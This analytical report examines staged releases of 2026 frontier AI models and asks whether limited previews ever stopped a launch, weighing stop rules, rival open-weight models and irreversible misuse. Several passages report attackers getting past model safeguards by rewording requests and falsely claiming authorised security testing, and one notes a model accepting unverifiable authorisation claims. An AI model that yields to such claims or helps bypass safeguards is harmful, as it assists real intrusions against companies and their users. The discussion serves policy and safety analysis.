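OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. At first only about 20 customers could use it. ABC News described them as approved by the Trump administration, whereas OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the details.

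OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for the limited release. The first is that the government asked for it. OpenAI said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The second is that the model was a large step up, and tests can't anticipate every way that people might use it or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might have chosen some kind of phased release anyway, but the government's request probably explains the form it took. It could have looked to OpenAI as if Anthropic had just lost its best model for refusing to wait, and a short preview was a small concession by comparison.

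The preview also covered more models than the danger required, since it included two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as well as Sol. OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5's, which was already on sale, but also reported that all three new models had improved at hacking.

OpenAI had done most of its safety work before the preview began. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. For riskier requests, a classifier can pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviews the conversation and determines whether the answer can continue. OpenAI can also review an account's other conversations to help distinguish persistent attackers from security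 researchers who ask similar questions.

OpenAI wanted the preview to test whether these measures constrained misuse and whether they hindered legitimate work. Twenty trusted organisations could provide a lot of evidence about legitimate work but very little about misuse. But OpenAI kept paying expert red-teamers during the preview, and they were more likely than its customers to find weaknesses.

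The preview lasted about two weeks. By 10 July, the whole GPT-5.6 family was generally available through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*).

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its programme for early users, the Fairwind Program, on 2 September, before it had a model that needed one. The programme started with more than 650 partners and a smaller model built for security work, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) calls the head start this gives defenders an "adaptation window". Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on. Members may give access only to their own security staff and must use protections such as multi-factor authentication.

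These conditions address the kind of problem Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, when someone connected to a contractor gained unauthorised access. But they are harder to enforce across 650 organisations than across the fifty or so in Glasswing's first group.

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it to trusted defenders through Fairwind. Google says Argon can find, confirm and repair critical software flaws without human help. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The company also gave the US government early access under the voluntary process. The day before the announcement, Google's chief executive had signed an accord at the White House in which technology companies pledged to police the risks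 of their own systems.

The defenders and Google's own teams got a version without the safeguards against hacking. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Google was meanwhile adjusting those safeguards using feedback from early testers. It isn't clear who supplied this feedback, because people using the version without the safeguards can't report which requests the safeguards block.

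Early users produced some evidence of how Argon could help defenders. The security company Wiz used it to scan public infrastructure and found a critical flaw that earlier models had missed. The flaw was in software that hospitals around the world use, and it exposed people's sensitive information. Google didn't say whether anyone had fixed it, and didn't include an account of attempted misuse from this stage in its launch coverage.

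Argon became generally available on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a paid subscription to Google's AI Pro or Ultra plan, according to Oberoi (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, but any ordinary customer could buy one, so this still counts as general availability. On the same day, Google added hundreds more partners to Fairwind, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

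### How the three releases compare

| Restricted model | First outside users | General availability | Time between | Source of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, 7 April | None for this model; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | Nine weeks | Anthropic's own decision |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers, 26 June | By 10 July | Two weeks | The US government's request |
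| Gemini 4 Argon | Defenders in Fairwind, 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | Google's decision, alongside voluntary government vetting |

Of the three companies, only Anthropic put a separate public release between its restricted model and its general one, so only Anthropic could have learned from ordinary customers before going further. OpenAI and Google released their models to trusted partners and then directly to everyone. Two weeks is long enough to fix an overactive classifier or patch some important software but, by Solaiman's estimate, too short for substantial research on a system's social effects.

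Later releases have kept the general pattern. OpenAI began with selected organisations when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic again issued its next Mythos-class model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The split between a public version and one for trusted users has therefore continued past the original launch, and it isn't a stage that ends with Anthropic removing the safeguards for everyone.

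A permanent split depends heavily on vetting. In automated tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse and accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5, another of the company's models. With some of the classifiers off, someone who gets into the trusted group under false pretences or through a contractor's account faces fewer obstacles.

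## Has a staged release plan ever stopped a release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each started with a small group of users in 2026 and, within weeks, sold the public either the same model or a closely related one. We would expect this whether early use had revealed nothing alarming or the companies had already decided to go ahead. Looking for releases that did not go ahead as planned helps distinguish these explanations. In the strict sense, a staged plan has stopped a release if the developer planned a further stage, saw people misuse the system at an earlier one, and delayed or cancelled the next stage because of that misuse.

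| Release | Planned next stage | Stop rule published in advance | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model in a few months | A loose one: partners' findings or malicious use "could change" the plan | Completed | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3, from 2020 | Access without a waiting list | None known | Completed after more than a year | OpenAI became confident that it could detect misuse |
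| Voice Engine, 2024 | A preview for up to 100 developers | None known, but two conditions for wide release | Narrowed to about 10 partners; cloning later returned in another product | Outside feedback |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Publication of the weights | None known | Delayed twice, then completed | Tests before release, for the second delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None for this model; a broad release for later ones of its class | None known, but one condition: strong enough safeguards | Withheld from general sale; Fable 5 followed | Tests before release |
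| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | None, since it was already on general sale | None known | Reversed, then restored after nearly three weeks | A government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | General availability "in the coming weeks" | None known | First stage narrowed, then plan completed | A government request |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Paying API customers and subscribers | None known | Completed after 13 days | Google reported no reason to stop |

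None of the eight clearly fits the strict description. GPT-3 comes closest, because the misuse OpenAI was finding may have delayed the next stage, when it ended the waiting list. But OpenAI didn't miss any published date, and a new service can have a waiting list for other reasons, such as a shortage of servers.

### What has stopped or delayed releases

Tests before release have influenced release decisions more than observed misuse has. Anthropic said it was not selling Mythos Preview because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", which it had measured itself before any outside partner could have misused them. According to the April plan that Willison quotes, Anthropic never intended to put the model on general sale, so there was no later public stage to cancel. This is still the clearest case in which evidence kept a finished model off the market.

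OpenAI's open-weight model is a better example of a changed release date. In June 2025, Sam Altman moved the release from early summer to later in the summer. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. He didn't mention any misuse by early users. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss in August.

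Governments and other outsiders prompted most of the remaining changes. Feedback from policymakers and others led OpenAI to narrow the Voice Engine preview. The order against Fable 5 was the only intervention that took a model off general sale, and it followed a report by researchers who were looking for a weakness. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says nobody had shown the company a worrying jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak. Even if those reports are right, officials acted on a fear of misuse rather than an actual case.

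The government's power over GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved OpenAI's general launch on 9 July, after tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI had sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. A White House official denied any such approval and said decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the president's June order rules out compulsory licensing. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also called its limits voluntary. But the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market two weeks before the preview began, so OpenAI had good reason to take a government request seriously.

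Misuse has changed what developers offer, but usually after the public already had the product. ElevenLabs restricted voice cloning to paying customers after the 4chan clips, and Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code after people misused it. Neither company was deciding whether to open a further stage. OpenAI suspended early access to Sora after some testers opened it to the public, but launched it the following month. An early stage worked as intended in 2026, when OpenAI paused its staff's access to a new model, but the problem was the model's own conduct rather than misuse.

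### The objection that the decision comes first

One explanation for this record is that developers first decide to release a model, then describe the rollout as a safety test. Mizrahi's complaint in The Hill that gradual deployment is an empty safety measure was partly about this.

If the objection is right, the trial has no value as a source of evidence. In the earlier example, where a release worth 100 units had a 10% chance of causing 500 units of harm, a perfect trial raised the expected value from 50 to 89.5. If the developer expands access whatever the trial reveals, the value falls back to 50.

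A developer may also cancel only some of the time when a trial reveals a problem. The trial then adds 39.5 times the chance that it reveals the problem times the chance that the developer then cancels. If the trial catches half of all problems and the developer cancels in one case out of five, the value is 53.95. Better monitoring would help very little here, since even a perfect trial would raise the value to 57.9.

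Announced launch plans are some evidence for the objection. On the first day of the Sol preview, OpenAI said it planned to make the model generally available in the coming weeks. It also published prices and announced that Sol would run on hardware from the chip company Cerebras in July, at first for selected customers. The preview was supposed to test whether the safeguards worked, but OpenAI announced these plans before it had any results. Google was slightly less definite about Argon, for which it had not confirmed a general launch date, as *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported. But Zorz reported that Google named the next customers and an introductory price while it was still adjusting the safeguards.

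This evidence is fairly weak, because a company can plan for the likely outcome and still be willing to change course. Businesses need to know roughly when they can buy a product and what it will cost. OpenAI had also announced plans for its open-weight model in 2025, and it postponed the release twice. Stronger evidence that a staged release is a formality would be a developer seeing serious misuse in an early stage and releasing on schedule anyway. Outsiders can't check for this, because OpenAI and Google have published so little about misuse in their 2026 previews.

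Anthropic's timing is more puzzling. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the programme. It also said that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed. Anthropic released Fable 5 one week later.

Anthropic can't have built the safeguards from scratch in that week, since testers had been attacking them for weeks before the launch. Perhaps the safeguards existed on 2 June but Anthropic hadn't yet decided they were good enough, or perhaps somebody had written the announcement earlier and nobody updated it. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, gave the first kind of explanation to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. She said the company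 released the model when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards. But Anthropic didn't say which result had made it more confident.

Nolan also pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to show investors its best product, but also a reason to avoid a disaster just before the sale, so the filing is weak evidence about the decision. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 is more relevant because it described a broad release of Mythos-class models as the company's "eventual goal" before the rehearsal had produced any findings. This suggests the rehearsal could affect when and how Anthropic released such a model, but was much less likely to affect whether it did.

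### Good reasons for a record without cancellations

A developer that takes its trials seriously should still expand access most of the time, because most trials won't reveal a serious problem. Six of the releases in the table, all except Fable 5 and the open-weight model, had an early stage with outside users and then some wider release. Suppose each had a 10% chance of a serious misuse problem, and that every developer would have stopped if its trial had revealed one. If the trials revealed every such problem, there would still be a 53% chance that none of the six releases was stopped. If they revealed only half, the chance would be 74%.

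The record should therefore change our minds only a little. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that these trials were real tests or formalities should now put the chance of formalities at about 65%, or 58% if the trials catch half of the problems. The evidence would be stronger if serious problems were common. With a 30% risk per release and perfect trials, six real tests would all come back clean only about 12% of the time. (These figures treat the six releases as independent, which is generous, since OpenAI made four of them.)

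By contrast, most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. But many of those drugs fail because they don't work, and AI developers don't have to prove to a regulator that a chatbot works. They also test models heavily before giving outsiders access, so the worst candidates may never reach an early-access group.

Another reply is that we may not hear about cancelled releases. A company that abandons a model after a bad trial among its staff has little reason to say so. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. If they had found something terrible, Google could have dropped the model before the public heard of it.

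This reply is weaker for trials with outside users. If Google had cancelled Argon after giving it to members of a programme with more than 650 organisations, somebody would have noticed. Staff trials are also a poor way to discover misuse. Hidden cancellations probably exist, but most were likely due to weak performance, cost or failed safety tests.

Even when a trial doesn't change the release date, it can improve the safeguards. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" to the release after going back and forth with the administration. A table that records only release dates would omit those changes. OpenAI also improved its classifier for sexual images after the small DALL-E 3 trial, and still launched the system.

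Fixing a problem can even be better than cancelling the release. Suppose a perfect trial reveals the problem in the example above, and the developer adds a safeguard and releases the model. The trial has already caused 5 units of harm, so the safeguard can reduce only the remaining 495.

| Response when the trial reveals a problem | Value if there is a problem | Expected value of the whole plan |
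|---|---:|---:|
| Release with no change | −400 | 50 |
| Add a safeguard that prevents 50% of the remaining harm | −152.5 | 74.75 |
| Cancel the release | −5 | 89.5 |
| Add a safeguard that prevents 90% of the remaining harm | 45.5 | 94.55 |

Cancelling a release is better than releasing with the weaker safeguard but worse than releasing with the stronger one. Cancelling and releasing are about equally good when the safeguard prevents 80% of the remaining harm. So a developer that never cancels a release might be making good decisions, but only if its safeguards work very well and it has checked that they do.

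This reply supports the case for learning from users less than it might seem to. Altman credited talks with the government for the changes to GPT-5.6, and Fable 5's new classifier was a response to Amazon's researchers. OpenAI did learn from ordinary early users of DALL-E 3, and it published before-and-after scores. Without that kind of detail, a company can claim that a trial improved any of its launches.

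### How to tell a test from a formality

A written stop rule is the most obvious sign of a real test, because it commits the developer before the results come in and before a launch date creates pressure to explain them away. GPT-2's release came closest to having one, but OpenAI said only that a change of plan was "plausible", which would have been consistent with almost any later decision. A useful stop rule has to specify what the developer will count, what number is too high, and what happens if the count exceeds it.

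The rule also has to require the developer to look hard enough. Suppose a developer promises to delay the general launch of a model if it confirms even one attempt to use it for an attack. With 20 randomly chosen users and an attack rate of one in 10,000, it would have only a 0.2% chance of finding a case, so the promise would almost never delay the launch. If it had to monitor 30,000 such users first, the chance would be 95%, assuming that it detects every attempt. At a rate of one in a million, the stricter rule would delay the launch only about 3% of the time. A developer that selects trusted users would need many more of them to have the same chance of finding an attempt, and might never be able to meet that standard honestly.

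Developers have written rules of this kind for what a model can do, but much less often for what people do with it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the company reported that Sol didn't cross it. No equivalent threshold covered misuse during the preview. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which is closer to a rule about misuse. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks, but even that would commit Anthropic only to "preliminary mitigations".

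Some plans, such as those for Mythos-class models and Voice Engine, set a condition for going ahead instead of one for stopping. In principle this is stricter, because a developer that learns nothing has to wait, whereas under a stop rule it can go ahead. But if the condition is vague, the developer can say it has been met whenever it likes. Between 2 and 9 June, Anthropic went from lacking the necessary safeguards to having them, and outsiders had no number to check.

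Stop rules face two reasonable objections. A list of misuses written in advance will leave out those nobody foresaw, which are the kind a trial is best suited to find. A strict rule could also let a prankster or a competitor halt a release by misusing the model on purpose. A developer could deal with both problems by keeping the right to stop when the rule doesn't require it, or continue when the rule says to stop, as long as it publishes its reasons so that it can't quietly ignore a result it doesn't like.

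It also matters who applies the rule, so Guerreiro and colleagues would give the decision to a regulator. Large drug trials often have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 and doesn't sell models, so it might seem suited to a similar role, but the White House says the companies are free to ignore its findings.

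The Fable 5 order shows that giving outsiders the power to stop a release isn't enough. The government had no revenue at stake, but it acted without a published standard. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web. These commitments are sensible, but they don't specify what would lead the government to suspend the next model. A decision-maker without a financial stake still needs a written rule, partly because officials can have political reasons for a decision.

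Finally, a real test should produce results that other people can read before the next stage begins. For each stage, a developer could publish the number of users, how many attempts at misuse it detected and confirmed, and what it changed in response. OpenAI did some of this for DALL-E 2 in May 2022, two months before it began inviting a million people. The 2026 releases did worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to the model's safety, but it came out on 13 October, the day Argon went on general sale, which was too late for anyone to use it to argue for waiting.

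## What can a staged release teach when rivals offer the same abilities?

A stop rule applies only to the developer that wrote it. Someone who can't get what they want from Fable 5 can try another company's chatbot or download a model that nobody monitors. Rival models therefore make the evidence from an early stage harder to interpret. They also give a developer a reason to shorten that stage and reduce how much harm waiting can prevent.

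### Attackers can go elsewhere

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a wider effort involving at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines.

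OpenAI found out about the campaign only because the user came back for help with the paperwork. A more careful operator would have done the paperwork elsewhere too, and OpenAI's records would have shown only a dangerous request and a successful refusal.

Displacement can also make a developer's misuse figures improve when total misuse hasn't fallen. Suppose 1,000 people use AI for fraud, 800 of them use one developer's model, and the developer catches half of those, or 400. Then a rival releases an unmonitored model, and only 200 of the fraudsters stay with the first developer. It still catches half of them, but that is now only 100 cases, although there is as much fraud as before. If the developer had added a safeguard in the meantime, it could easily credit the safeguard with the drop.

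Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This finding is hard to interpret. Fable 5's safeguards may have kept criminals away, but the model was on sale for only about nine weeks of that period, the report covers selected cases, and criminals may have found older Claude models or a rival's model good enough.

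It isn't clear how many attackers have moved to open-weight models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. But the security company CrowdStrike found that four hacking groups active between May and August 2026 mostly used Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's account, adds that all four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be running authorised security tests.

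These groups used a monitored service even though they had a free, unmonitored alternative, presumably because the service worked better and they could get past its safeguards. This helps anyone trying to learn from usage records, but it also suggests that more attackers will leave monitored services as safeguards get stronger and open-weight models improve.

Some attackers move only part of their work to rival models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of cases in which people appeared to use several models. For example, an influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Each provider sees only one step, and a video prompt may look harmless without the rest of the campaign.

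### When the rival is a leaked copy

The unmonitored alternative can be a copy of the developer's own model. Stability AI was about to publish Stable Diffusion's weights when they leaked in August 2022. The leak didn't change the company's plan much, but it cut the hosted stage to twelve days, leaving little time to see how people used the model.

LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, which undermined Meta's plan to share the model only with approved researchers. Meta could still approve researchers one by one, but it no longer knew who had the model and couldn't tighten the conditions if an early user did something alarming. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

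A leak undermines a staged release more than a replication does. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 had to pay for computing and got a similar model, whereas someone with leaked weights gets the model itself for free. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't stop a rival from training a model that is just as good.

### How long the lead lasts

Estimates of the lead depend on how people measure it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score, and the 93-day figure also includes the 29 days since then. The 64-day figure is more relevant to a developer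 deciding how long to wait, because it measures how long an equally good open-weight model took to appear.

The gap in cybersecurity is longer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) say this estimate compares today's best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months ago. If they are counting back from October, the figure includes the roughly two months since GLM-5.3's release, and the gap at release was closer to four or five months.

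That would fit the estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which compares release dates.

| Comparison | Gap | How it is counted |
|---|---:|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days | Public release of the closed model to publication of the weights |
| The same | 93 days | Public release of the closed model to 3 December |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Apparently back from October 2026 |
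| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | Release to release |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated network attacks | About 5 months | Release of Mythos 5 to publication of the weights |

The 4–7 month estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also puts the gap for most of 2025 at 6 to 10 months. The last row relies on AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest.

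Anthropic took 63 days to go from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, only one day less than the shortest gap in the table. The comparison is a little misleading, because Raschka starts counting when a closed model goes on public sale, and Anthropic's restricted stage came before that. A better comparison starts on 7 April, when Mythos Preview reached its first outside users. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Anthropic's researchers compare with Mythos Preview, came out more than four months later, in August, so no open-weight rival caught up during the restricted stage.

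A closed rival may have offered the same abilities during a staged release. In April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. Customers could buy GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview, though OpenAI could at least monitor how they used it.

Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly in practice. In one test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. As Raschka notes, companies also have unreleased models, so their private lead is longer than the public one. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before anyone outside the company got it.

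### The pressure to shorten a stage

Competition can shorten the trial a developer should run, because the developer loses more by waiting. In the earlier example, a trial that always revealed a serious problem was worth 39.5 units more than an immediate release. If each week of a trial has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that exists, the first week is worth 3.95 units, and every further week is worth 10% less than the one before. If the developer loses 1 unit for each week it waits, the trial should run for fourteen weeks. If a rival launches a similar product and customers begin to leave, the loss might rise to 3 units a week, and the trial should stop after three weeks.

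A rival's launch gives the first developer more reason to hurry, because its customers can now switch to a similar product. But customers who switch don't lose much, so a delay by the first developer does less harm to the public than it did before.

Some evidence suggests that developers feel competitive pressure, but none shows that it has shortened a particular stage. Brundage said in 2022 that some OpenAI researchers wanted to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up. The restricted stages of 2026 also got shorter, from nine weeks to about two, but these were different models with different safeguards, and the US government influenced the timing of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that shortened a stage because of competition would probably prefer to give a different reason.

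Open-weight developers have also used short stages. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after it opened hosted access. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such delays matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because they are the developer's last chance to fix problems before the weights are public.

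### Withholding what others already offer

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents less harm. In the earlier example, a full release was worth 100 units but had a 10% chance of causing 500 units of harm. Suppose some of this harm would happen anyway, because attackers would use a rival's model.

| Share of the harm that would happen anyway | Value of releasing at once | Value with a perfect trial first | Gain from the trial |
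|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50 | 89.5 | 39.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 89.75 | 14.75 |
| 80% | 90 | 89.9 | −0.1 |

At 80%, even a perfect trial has no value, because the release would add at most 100 units of harm. That is no more than its benefit, so bad results would give the developer no reason to cancel.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the real world is close to this. He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often giving only vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past each one by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. Uren argues that an open-weight model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same, and that trying to keep dangerous models from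 criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

This argument is convincing for ordinary hacking but less so for the newest abilities. An open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview took more than four months to appear, and Uren himself wrote that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. The share of harm that would happen anyway therefore differs by ability and rises over time. Attackers also need a model to be cheap and easy to use, which is partly why GPT-2 caused so little trouble. Cost is unlikely to stop attackers now. AISI spent about $85 on a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5, and estimated that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

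Moonshot appears to have used this kind of reasoning when it prepared Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't push the limits of what is freely available. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
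|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to just below. By Moonshot's standard, the release added nothing new, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which people had been able to download since July. If each open-weight developer aims to stay just behind the current leader, they can all keep improving as long as one of them goes first.

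Unlike a classifier, a gap in the training data still limits what a model knows after people download it. Someone with enough skill could train the missing knowledge back in, but few criminals would do this if DeepSeek's model is already better.

Some developers have written a version of this argument into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk in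 such a case. If it used the clause, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

OpenAI's conditions are sensible, especially the one requiring a public admission, because otherwise a company could loosen its safeguards and call it routine tuning. For example, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive in June 2026, but didn't give a reason for the change. The model also beat Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, but that doesn't show OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

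GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of release these clauses were meant for. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But OpenAI did not loosen its protections across the board in response. A month after GLM-5.3 came out, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which refused far more jailbreak attempts than its predecessor.

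A standard can also loosen without anybody deciding to change it. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks compares each one with existing tools, and when Anthropic made that comparison for Fable 5, it included the open-weight Kimi K2.7. This is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, but it means that a jailbreak's severity rating can fall as soon as another company releases a model, even if the jailbreak helps an attacker just as much as before.

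If five developers offer similar models, each can correctly claim that withholding its own model would prevent little harm, even though withholding all five would prevent a lot.

### What a head start is still worth

Even a lead of only a few months gives a developer time to help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This benefit lasts after a rival catches up, because attackers with GLM-5.3 can't exploit a flaw that everyone has already fixed.

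After finding a flaw, defenders still have to get a fix to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It identified the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the flaw before users receive the fix. A head start helps defenders much more if software companies also deliver their fixes faster.

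Restricting a model also leaves some defenders without it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers can now work unobserved with open-weight models while most defenders can't use the best closed ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because safeguards stopped American models from helping. This is a reason to admit more defenders to the early stage, as Google later did with its 650 partners, rather than to skip that stage.

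### Learning from other people's releases

A developer can learn from a rival's release. Nobody needed Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.3 on Firefox or attack its safeguards, and other developers can use the results to decide how to release their own models. They can also learn what criminals do with an ability without supplying it themselves.

But open-weight models leave no central record of use, so investigators mostly learn about the attackers who make mistakes. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied had left their AI infrastructure exposed on the open internet. The hacker in Addis Ababa edited his CV on the same server he used for his attacks. More careful attackers are probably missing from this evidence.

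Developers could also coordinate their stages, so that nobody loses customers by waiting. They have begun with the shared severity scale, and Just Security describes Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as parallel attempts to give defenders a head start. Neither the scale nor the programmes commit a company to a minimum length for a stage. Such a commitment would be hard to sustain if it covered only American companies, since Z.ai and Moonshot could end everyone's lead by publishing weights. Still, both of those companies gave something up to take precautions, so they would not necessarily reject a common standard.

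Rival developers may find it easier to share evidence of misuse than to coordinate release dates. If a fraudster leaves ChatGPT for Claude, OpenAI sees a fall in misuse and Anthropic sees a rise, and only someone with both sets of records can tell that the total hasn't changed. Pooling records would help much less with people who have moved to a downloaded model, because nobody has records of what they do with it.

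## What if the first serious misuse cannot be undone?

ElevenLabs, OpenAI and X all changed their products after people misused them, in time to prevent at least some further harm. Iterative deployment depends on developers still being able to prevent harm after the first misuse.

Learning by trial and error requires errors that are small, visible and repairable. A large error can cause the disaster the trial was supposed to prevent, nobody learns from an unnoticed one, and the lesson from an irreparable one comes too late for the people it hurt. The objection to iterative deployment is that the worst kinds of misuse fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so a limited release is a bad way to find out about them.

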